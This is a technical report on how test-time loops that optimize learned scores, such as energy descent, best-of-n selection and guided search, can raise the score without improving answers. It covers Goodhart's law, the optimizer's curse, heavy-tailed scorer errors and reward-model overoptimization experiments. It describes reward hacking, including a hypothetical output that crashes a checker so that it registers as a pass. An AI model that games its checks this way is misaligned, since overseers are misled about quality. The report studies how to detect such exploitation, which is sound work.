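# Telling real improvement from exploitation when a test-time loop optimizes a learned score

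## What a test-time loop optimizes and why its score can mislead

Test-time computation is the work a machine-learning system does on a particular question after training has ended and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. In the simplest design, a network takes in the question and produces an answer in one forward pass. Many newer systems alter a first answer over many small steps, or produce several answers and choose among them, guided by a learned function that scores how good each candidate is. In this report, a *loop* is explicit iteration of this kind, which changes or selects answers at test time to raise a learned score. The *single pass* is the answer the same system gives before any iteration or selection.

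The learned number is called a *proxy score* because it stands in for the quality people want, such as a correct proof or a working program. It can come from a verifier (a network that estimates whether an answer is right) or a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer). It can also be the negative of an energy, which is a learned quantity that training makes low for good answers. A loop is designed to raise its proxy score, so the score will almost always rise, whether or not the answers improve. To check whether they do, an evaluator applies a *reference measure* to the loop's answers, which is a measure of quality that the loop never uses.

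### Three kinds of loop

The contrast between a single pass and descent on a learned energy is easiest to see in the notation of *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (2022). A feedforward network computes f(x), which maps a question x straight to an answer. An energy-based system learns a function E(x, y) of the question and a candidate answer together, and its answer is the y that makes E lowest. Learning E amounts to learning to check solutions, which for some problems is easier than learning to produce them. The inputs to the loop are the question and a starting candidate, often random noise. Each iteration works out how the energy would change under small changes to the candidate and moves the candidate a short way downhill:

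y_new = y − λ∇E(x, y)

where ∇E is the slope of the energy with respect to the candidate and λ sets the length of the step. Only the candidate changes, E scores it, and the last candidate comes out as the answer. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, run the descent on an internal state, which the system decodes into an answer at the end. The same learned energy guides the steps, supplies the stopping signal (a slope close to zero) and picks the winner when the solver runs several times.

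In best-of-n, a generator such as a language model draws n complete answers to a question, the scorer gives each one a number, and the user receives the answer with the highest number. The loop chooses among the answers without changing them, and with n = 1 it is the single pass. The procedure is also commonly called rejection sampling or reranking (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that running a descent solver from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest energy is best-of-n, with the negative energy as the reward. An energy-based solver can therefore use extra computation for more steps per candidate, more candidates, or both.

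Step-by-step search applies the scorer before an answer is complete. The generator writes a solution in pieces, such as one line of a calculation at a time, and a process reward model, a verifier for unfinished solutions, rates each partial solution. Beam search extends several partial solutions in parallel, keeps a fixed number with the highest ratings, and repeats until these solutions are complete. Tree search can also return to an earlier branch. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Dai and Du identify the ideal rating, up to a constant, as the probability that the generator would finish correctly from that point. The search produces a complete solution that rated well at every stage. Because the ratings determine which partial solutions the generator continues, a mistaken rating on the second line can eliminate every solution that would have started that way, unless the search backtracks.

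### A Sudoku solver and its reference measure

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits filled in. A solver must fill in the rest so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024) built a solver that learns an energy from pairs of puzzles and solutions, without anyone programming the rules. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes the general method as training the energy to be low at observed data, then minimizing it at inference.

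Du and colleagues shape the energy in two ways. They add noise to a correct solution and train the slope of the energy so that a downhill step removes the noise. They also train the energy to be lower for the correct solution than for a corrupted copy. They add this comparison because the denoising objective is local, so the energy can slope towards the solution from nearby and still have its lowest point somewhere else. At test time the solver starts from noise and descends a series of landscapes, from smooth ones, which are easy to optimize, to sharp ones, which determine the digits precisely. On each landscape the published algorithm accepts a step only if it lowers the energy. Because of this rule, the energy curve would fall on both solved and unsolved puzzles.

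The reference measure is based on the rules of Sudoku. An evaluator can count the digits missing from each of the 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) and add up the counts. A correct board scores zero. Changing one 5 to a 3 on a correct board gives a count of three, because the 5 is now missing from its row, its column and its box. *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026) contains a smooth version for boards whose cells hold probabilities instead of settled digits. For each group and each digit, this version adds up the nine cells' probabilities for that digit, subtracts one and squares the result, then averages over all 243 combinations.

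In that paper the formula is one term of an energy, so it would not qualify as a reference measure for any loop that descends the energy. Even an exact measure can serve as a reference only if the loop has no access to it. The paper's maze task meets this condition because the evaluation computes the exact validity of a path only after decoding and does not feed the result back to the loop.

Even when the rules are exact, designing an evaluator involves choices. The evaluator must check that a board keeps the digits the puzzle gave, or the solver could get a perfect score of zero with a valid board that solves a different puzzle. It can either count missing digits or record only whether the puzzle is solved. A loop can reduce the number of missing digits on a thousand boards without solving one more puzzle, so it would look useful only if the evaluator counts missing digits.

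### Three ways for the score to rise

An energy has no natural unit, so a fall of 40 cannot be compared directly with a number of missing digits. The evaluator can instead record the energy and the number of missing digits for ordinary boards from before any search, then fit a curve that converts an energy into an expected number of missing digits. The curve then predicts how much the loop should improve the boards. The *exploitation gap* is the improvement predicted from the proxy score minus the improvement in the reference measure, with both on the same scale.

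Suppose a network proposes a first board in a single pass and energy descent then refines it. (Du and colleagues start from noise, but suggest using a network for initial solutions to speed up their method.) The first board has 12 missing digits, and descent lowers its energy to a level at which the curve predicts 2 missing digits. The numbers are invented, and the energy is identical in every row.

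| What happens to quality | Missing digits after the loop | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as much as predicted | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rises by less | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Falls | 15 | 10 | −3 | 13 |

Inspecting the energy cannot show which row describes the solver. When both are on the same scale, the proxy score is the answer's quality plus the scorer's error on that answer, and the loop logs only the sum. If the score rises by ten, quality may have risen by ten with no change in error, risen by four while error rose by six, or fallen by three while error rose by thirteen. Running the loop longer does not separate quality from error, because it only logs more sums.

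Convergence does not show that an answer is correct either. Chen and colleagues caution that descent can settle at spurious minima, where the slope is zero but the decoded answer is wrong. Repeated runs that end at the same low energy are also weak evidence, because the same scorer ranked them all and its errors affect every run. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes assigns a lower energy to a board that breaks the rules than to the true solution. On such a puzzle, the lowest-energy answer is wrong, so a better optimizer is more likely to return a wrong answer.

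### Goodhart's law and its variants

The problem long predates learned scorers. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin later recast the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

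Goodhart's law covers several failures that call for different tests and remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional in skill than in height. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest proxy favors both a high goal value and lucky noise. Among a hundred Sudoku boards with the same number of missing digits, the energies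 will still differ somewhat, and best-of-100 will return a board whose energy happens to be too low. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also comparatively mild. Gao and colleagues give simple assumptions about the noise under which the effect makes quality rise by less than predicted but cannot make it fall.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes candidates outside the range where the score was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. The proxy may be a simplification that fits ordinary cases and fails elsewhere, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may follow a different rule in the extreme region, as when the wind exceeds what an anemometer can register and the readings no longer track the damage. For learned scorers, Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer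 answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and a search will then return answers far longer than any for which that was true. *Embedded Agency* stresses that such failures are hard to anticipate because the behaviour can change abruptly. Extremal Goodhart can also make quality fall, which selection on simple noise does not explain.

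The scorer can also steer a loop toward its own errors. Best-of-n encounters only the scorer's errors on candidates that the generator happens to produce. Gradient descent moves the candidate wherever the energy falls, including where it should not, and can build a candidate that no generator would have proposed. Much the same process produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misjudge them. Gao and colleagues consider the research on these examples closely related to their own.

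Steering is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call the "non-causal cobra effect", named after the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In this variant, the agent adopts the measure as its target, and the pressure it applies worsens the selection on noise or pushes the candidates into the extreme region. Steering does not quite fit their adversarial Goodhart category, which requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure, because a loop has no goal apart from the score its designer gave it. It is best understood as a way of reaching the regressional and extremal failures faster.

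Causal Goodhart, the remaining type, occurs when someone changes the measure without changing the outcome it is meant to track, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades by altering the records. It can arise with a learned scorer when length and quality share a cause, such as informativeness, and the search adds length without adding information. Gao and colleagues expect it to look much like the regressional type in their measurements.

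*Exploitation* here means a rise in proxy score that comes from the scorer's errors rather than from better answers. It does not require intent, and a procedure as simple as sorting a list of numbers can cause it. Gao and colleagues reserve the word "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates its scorer, and they did not expect the models in their study to be capable of that.

The variants describe causes. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes instead, by what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy becomes ever stricter:

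- *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation fades to zero among the selected cases, yet the goal still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the expected goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal sinks to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had earlier distinguished a weak form of the law, where over-optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They tied the distinction to how often the proxy makes very large errors. These definitions describe the limit of unbounded optimization, which real loops do not reach. A loop that stops after a hundred candidates can show an exploitation gap even when the limit is benign, or a healthy gain even when the strong form holds in the limit.

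### What depends on the distinction

The contribution of explicit iteration to a system's performance is the loop's result minus the single pass's result. If both are measured with the proxy score, the difference counts exploitation as a benefit of iterating. The Sudoku loop would get credit for repairing ten missing digits when it had repaired four, or had added three more. It is also possible to underestimate the value of iteration. A loop that shows no gain on the reference measure may have had a poor scorer, and the same iteration with a better one might have helped a good deal.

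A developer's spending and design decisions depend on how much the search really adds. Dai and Du describe a trade-off between running the search on every question and fine-tuning the generator once so that its single pass approximates what the search would have returned. The baseline needs as much care as the score. A solver that starts from random noise has no meaningful answer before its first step, so any loop will look indispensable when compared with that noise.

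## What theory predicts when the best-scoring answer is chosen

Best-of-n is the easiest loop to analyse because it only picks among answers the generator has already produced. We can write the proxy score as S = V + e, where V is the answer's quality and e is the scorer's error on it. We assume that V and e are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions centred on zero, so errors are distributed the same way for good and bad answers.

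### Independent normal errors

For normal variables, the best prediction of V from S is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of V and S divided by the variance of S. Since V and e are independent, the covariance of V with V + e is simply Var(V), and the variance of S is the sum of the two variances. The average quality of answers with score S is therefore

E[V | S] = S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

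Gao and colleagues use the same formula to describe regressional Goodhart. When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, because V and e have the same distribution and so each makes up half of any total on average.

The formula applies to the winner of best-of-n as well as to an answer picked at random. Selection uses only the scores, so once we know the winner's score, the fact that it won adds nothing about its quality. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. If V and e each have variance 1, S has a standard deviation of √2, which gives these averages:

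| n | Winner's proxy score | Winner's quality | Quality under oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the rise in score is real improvement in quality. Quality never falls as n grows, but it rises slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states the classical result that the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that value as n grows. Going from 10 answers to 100 adds about 0.7 to quality, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.5.

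The last column shows oracle selection, which picks the best of the same candidates by their true quality. Selection with the noisy scorer achieves 71 per cent of the oracle's result at every n. So a scorer can overstate the quality of the answer it picks by a factor of two and still be well worth using.

The example also shows that the exploitation gap depends on how the evaluator converts scores into quality. An evaluator who takes the score at face value predicts an improvement of 2.18 at n = 10, finds 1.09, and reports a gap of 1.09. If the evaluator first fits a conversion curve to ordinary answers, as in the Sudoku example, the curve will match the formula above and predict 1.09, so the gap is zero. This conversion already accounts for the noise, so any remaining gap suggests that the error is worse than independent normal error or that the curve fits badly at high scores.

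### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the shortfall between 2.18 and 1.09 the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

The proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's overestimate, which averages zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

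In Smith and Winkler's basic example, three options have the same true value, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average, and by 1.54 when there are ten options. Since the options are equally good, all of the apparent gain is error. Differences between the true values reduce this disappointment, though less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the published 0.22.

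Only differences between the answers' errors affect which answer is chosen, so errors that the answers share do less harm. If a reward model overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each noisy estimate with a prior expectation, which lowers high estimates. With normal variables, this adjustment is the formula for E[V | S]. When every candidate's score is equally noisy, the adjustment corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the loop still returns the same answer. When some scores are noisier than others, it can change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example of ten boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50, while the other nine each hold 45 coins but have labels that are off by up to 19 either way, and the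 highest label is 60. Choosing the highest label gets 45 coins, while discounting the noisy labels gets 50.

A loop that repeatedly revises one answer faces a related problem, because it keeps the changes that appear to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a change that does one unit of real harm, measured with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The noise makes such a change look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. The changes that pass appear to gain about 0.53 on average, though each one actually loses 1. If most proposed changes are harmful, a rule that accepts only improvements in the score can repeatedly accept harmful ones.

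### Errors with heavy tails

Quality never falls in the normal model because very large normal errors are so rare. To score above a given threshold, an answer of quality 2 needs an error 2 points smaller than an average answer of quality 0 does. How much this helps depends on how rare large errors are. The table shows how many times more likely the better answer is to exceed the threshold under three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law under which the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³.

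| Score threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,700 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 82 million | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | about 10⁸⁶ | 7.4 | 1.06 |

If the score's errors are normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. If the errors are exponential, the evidence stops getting stronger, so quality levels off while the score keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived this plateau for quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors follow a power law, very high scores are almost no evidence of quality. A score of 100 almost certainly comes from one enormous error, and an average answer is about as likely to receive such an error as a good one.

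Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of the power-law result. They assume that quality and error are independent and that average quality is finite. The error must be "subexponential", which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, nearly all of it almost always comes from one of them. The tail of quality must also be lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t, where t is the threshold. Under these conditions, the average quality of answers that score above t returns to the average quality of all answers as t grows, so the search ends up no better than a random draw. They also proved that when errors are independent with sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of answers that score above t rises without limit.

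Their theorems concern answers above a threshold. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze best-of-n itself, with quality confined to a fixed range, and find the same three outcomes: continued improvement under normal errors, a plateau under errors with exponential tails, and a return to the average under heavy-tailed errors. The return can be very slow. In their simulations with Student-t errors, whose tails get heavier as the parameter ν gets smaller, quality peaked and then fell within 512 draws when ν was between 2.5 and 6. With ν = 30, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

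To check whether the errors of actual reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors without proving it. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under heavy selection. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors are not independent of quality.

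When a scorer's errors depend on answer quality, light tails offer much less protection. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is standard normal and the scorer is unbiased at every level of quality. Its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 on answers of middling quality (between −1 and 1), and it makes no errors on the rest. Extreme scores come almost entirely from middling answers with lucky errors, because the errors vary more than quality does, so the real gain approaches zero as selection gets stronger. Gui and colleagues show that the result is even worse if the errors vary most on the worst answers, because best-of-n then increasingly picks those answers and ends up doing worse than random selection. One simulated scorer failed even though its rank accuracy, which measures how well scores order answers overall, was 0.83.

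Dependence between error and quality is not always so damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed the case where the two are correlated and jointly normal. Quality still rises in proportion to the score as long as quality varies more than error. A positive correlation lowers the rate because error then makes up more of each high score.

### A rare trap

Quality can also rise and then fall when the scorer is almost perfect. Suppose quality is standard normal and the score equals quality, except that one output in 1,000 is a trap, which has quality −2 and outscores everything else. A trap might be a program that crashes the checker in a way that registers as a pass.

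With probability 0.999ⁿ, none of the n candidates is a trap and the winner is the truly best candidate. Otherwise the winner is a trap. At n = 10, the chance that a trap wins is 1 per cent and expected quality is about 1.50. At n = 100, the chance is 9.5 per cent and expected quality is 2.08, close to its peak. At n = 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent and expected quality is −0.07, slightly worse than a single answer drawn at random.

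The average at n = 1,000 obscures two very different outcomes. On 37 per cent of questions the loop returns a very good answer, with an average quality of 3.24, and on the rest it returns a trap. An evaluator would see this split by plotting the individual results.

Ordinary tests of the scorer would probably miss the trap. The scorer picks the better answer in 99.8 per cent of random pairs, and an evaluator who checked 100 answers by hand would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no trap. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if a scorer's faults affect only the highest-scoring fraction δ of answers, they have little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. So even if quality rises throughout a test on a pool of 256 answers, it may not keep rising at 1,000.

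### Why gradient search is harder to bound

Best-of-n sampling limits how often a rare fault can be chosen. If the generator produces a particular kind of answer with probability p, the chance that one appears among n draws, and so can be chosen, is at most n × p, however highly the scorer rates it. Best-of-100 can turn a one-in-a-million answer into at most a one-in-ten-thousand answer. An evaluator who knows roughly how often the generator produces a kind of bad answer can therefore bound the harm it does without knowing anything about the scorer. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching "very locally" around the generator.

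Unlike choosing the best of many samples, gradient search can build answers that the generator would not produce in any feasible number of draws. Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best one had a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸² under the language model used as the generator. Its score was unimpressive, so the search did not find a catastrophic fault. They caution that a stronger optimizer might find one, since they searched only part of the space.

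When a loop follows the slope of the score, the steepness of the scorer's errors matters, whereas best-of-n depends on their variance. Near a given candidate, a small step along the slope changes both quality and error. If the slopes of quality and error point in unrelated directions, the share of the rise in score that comes from quality is the squared steepness of quality divided by the sum of the two squared steepnesses. The best-of-n formula has the same form, with variances in place of squared steepnesses. A scorer's errors can be small on ordinary answers and still change steeply when someone alters an answer in an unusual direction. Scoring a thousand sampled answers measures the spread of the errors but gives very little information about their steepness.

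Adversarial examples are the precedent for this worry, and Gao and colleagues cite demonstrations of them from 2013 onwards in all kinds of neural networks. A simple case shows why deliberate changes to an input are far more effective than random ones. In this case, the scorer's error near some input is a plain sum over 10,000 coordinates, such as the pixels of an image. If every coordinate moves by a tiny amount ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the error typically changes by about 100ε. The best of 1,000 random attempts raises it by about 324ε. The gradient gives the right direction for every coordinate, so a single step with changes of the same size raises the error by 10,000ε. A random attempt would match that with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

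Keeping the search close to its starting point therefore offers only limited protection, because the score can have large errors even a short distance away. A bound that holds for any search has to use the largest error anywhere the search can reach, which usually cannot be calculated for a neural network. This region is particularly large for an energy-based solver that descends from random noise. Training may have shaped the energy well across the region, but tests on sampled answers cannot establish that.

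### What the shape of a curve reveals

Work by Gui and colleagues lets us determine exactly what information a curve of best-of-n quality against n contains. If we rank each question's candidates by score, the expected quality of best-of-n is a weighted average of the mean quality at each rank, and the weight shifts towards the top ranks as n grows. At n = 64, about half of the weight falls on the top 1 per cent. Conversely, the full curve for a pool of candidates determines the mean quality at every rank. Two scorers with the same mean quality at every rank therefore produce the same curve, even if one fails because of heavy-tailed noise and the other because of traps.

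A fall in measured quality larger than sampling error rules out some explanations. Gui and colleagues prove that independent errors of the normal or exponential type cannot cause such a fall, whatever the distribution of quality. Errors that are jointly normal with quality cannot produce a rise followed by a fall, because average quality is then a linear function of the score and moves in only one direction. Independent heavy-tailed errors eventually bring quality back to the average of a single draw, so a curve that settles well below that average suggests that the scorer particularly overrates bad answers.

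A rising curve rules out less, because independent normal error would produce one, and so does the trap example up to about n = 80. A flat stretch is even more ambiguous. The errors may have exponential tails, the candidates may include no better answers, or real gains and growing exploitation may be cancelling out for a while.

The proxy score's own curve is even less informative, because it rises in all of these cases. Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the highest scores, without any information about correctness, could predict where capping n would help. Across 65 task and reward model pairs, it did no better than chance.

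Even when quality clearly falls, the cause can be uncertain. Gui and colleagues took 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model from the Tulu 3 family. When the model was given both question and answer, they found no reliable fall in accuracy. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The reliable fall disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the change of format may have caused the drop.

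## Best-of-n experiments with a large reward model as the truth

Theory gives a list of ways a scorer may fail, but finding out which of them affects a particular scorer requires measuring the true quality of the winning answer at many values of n, averaged over many questions. Using human judgements for this would be very expensive, because the differences are small and each value of n needs a large number of judgements. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by treating a large reward model's scores as the true quality, and later studies have adopted their design.

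### The gold-model design

All the models in the original experiment belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters writes answers to everyday instructions. The *gold reward model*, whose score counts as an answer's true quality, is a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, serve as proxies.

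To train the proxies, the researchers collected 100,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt, and had the gold model label the higher-scoring one as better. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing. A proxy is trained only on which answer won each comparison, so it has to infer the gold model's standards from examples, as an ordinary reward model infers people's. In the best-of-n experiments, the proxy picks the winning answer, and the gold model's score for that answer is the reference measure.

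Gao and colleagues then made the scores comparable. They shifted every scale so that the generator's average answer scores zero, divided the gold scores by their standard deviation, and rescaled each proxy so that its score differences best predicted the gold model's preferences. These adjustments don't change which answer scores highest. The exploitation gap is then the proxy's gain minus the gold gain.

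One of their sample questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers:

| n | Winning answer, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

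The proxy score only goes up, while the gold score jumps about. A smooth gold curve appears only in the average over many questions.

### How far selection moves from the generator

The number n is an awkward measure of how hard a loop searches, since going from 1 answer to 10 matters far more than going from 1,000 to 1,010. Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares the distribution of the loop's answers with the generator's own:

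KL = average of log(probability under the loop / probability under the generator)

The average in the KL divergence is taken over the loop's answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case. If a search draws answers until one falls in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. For a subset containing the top 1 per cent of answers, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

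For best-of-n, let u be the fraction of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. Among ordinary answers, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this density is also the ratio of the two probabilities. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and among winners log u averages −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

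The KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. This comes to 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues took the formula from an appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

The derivation assumes that the generator practically never repeats itself. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a generator has two equally likely answers, even an endless search can at most return the better one every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They showed that the discrepancy is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 60,000, this bound guarantees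 an error below 1 nat only if no answer is more likely than about 1 in 7 billion. Paragraphs of text easily meet that condition, but a two-word reply like "A sponge" may not, and numerical answers often will not. In such cases, a curve of quality against n is still correct because the formula only relabels the horizontal axis, but the relabeled axis no longer measures divergence accurately.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different kinds of search. Gao and colleagues trained the generator against the same proxies by reinforcement learning, and it moved much farther in KL than best-of-n did for a similar effect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports the same pattern at equal proxy reward, and its human labelers found the two sets of answers about equally good. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while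 adding little KL, and that changes unrelated to the reward can add KL to no effect. The curves looked more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. That plot would also be better for comparing best-of-n with gradient descent on an energy.

### Drawing the whole curve from one pool

Gao and colleagues estimated best-of-n quality with a method from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) that needs far fewer answers than direct simulation. Direct simulation at n = 1,000 means drawing 1,000 answers, keeping the one with the highest proxy score, recording its gold score, and repeating until the average settles. Each repetition uses 1,000 answers, and the results give no estimate for n = 500.

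The evaluator draws a single pool of N answers to each question, gives every answer both scores, and sorts the pool from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If we now pick n answers from the pool at random, the answer in position i wins exactly when the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The chance of that is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each answer's gold score by its chance of winning and adding up gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-n quality. The same pool serves for every n up to N.

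If a pool holds four answers with gold scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2, listed from lowest to highest proxy score, the estimate at n = 1 is their mean, 1.5. At n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The second answer has the higher proxy score in one pair, the third in two and the top answer in three, so the estimate is 13/6, or about 2.17. The estimate rises to 2.25 at n = 3, then falls to 2, the gold score of the top answer, at n = 4.

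The estimates become less reliable as n approaches N. When n equals N, a single answer per question determines the result, and the estimates just below N depend on nearly the same few answers. An evaluator therefore needs many questions as well as a large pool of answers, which takes a lot of compute. For *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

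### The fitted curve

With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold gain over a single draw follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The slope at distance d is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and, because d is the square root of the divergence, four times the divergence.

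Past the best n, sampling more answers reduces the gain, but slowly. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at one standard deviation when d = 2, or n of about 150. At n = 60,000, which is 400 times the best n, the gain has fallen by about a third, to 0.66. It reaches zero at about 24 million answers.

If the errors were independent and normal, quality would be almost linear in d, so β measures the departure from that model. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the bend to extremal Goodhart, and the difference between α and the proxy score's steeper slope to regressional Goodhart. This interpretation is reasonable, but the curve cannot confirm it, because heavy-tailed independent errors would also produce a bend.

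The researchers found the formula by trying out different forms, which could easily have produced a curve that fits only the data used to choose it. After settling on the form with data up to n = 1,000, they ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve fitted to the earlier range predicted the later gold scores well. This is good evidence for the formula, although sixty times as many answers raise d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The formula predicts losses without limit, so at large enough d it must fail for any quality measure with a lowest value. A curve can also turn beyond the tested range, as in the trap example, so the success at n = 60,000 reflects how smoothly these particular proxies go wrong.

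Proxy scores were harder to predict than gold scores. They looked roughly linear in d, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and fits to the early part of the curve underestimated later proxy scores. The formula can therefore forecast the real gain from a longer search but not the exploitation gap.

### What changes the curve

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while holding the generator at 1.2B and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before the gold score fell. The trend was regular enough that the researchers could predict the peak gold score for each proxy size.

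More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only past a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust to selection, whether they reached that loss through size or data. If that holds, an ordinary accuracy test is informative about average robustness, though it would still miss a rare trap of the kind described earlier.

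As expected, the 6B generator started from better answers and gained less from selection than the 1.2B generator. Surprisingly, though, its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both generators. Because the real gain was smaller and the gap barely changed, exploitation made up a larger share of the apparent benefit. The proxy score will therefore probably exaggerate the loop's contribution more when the generator is stronger. Gao and colleagues tested only two generator sizes, so this conclusion is tentative.

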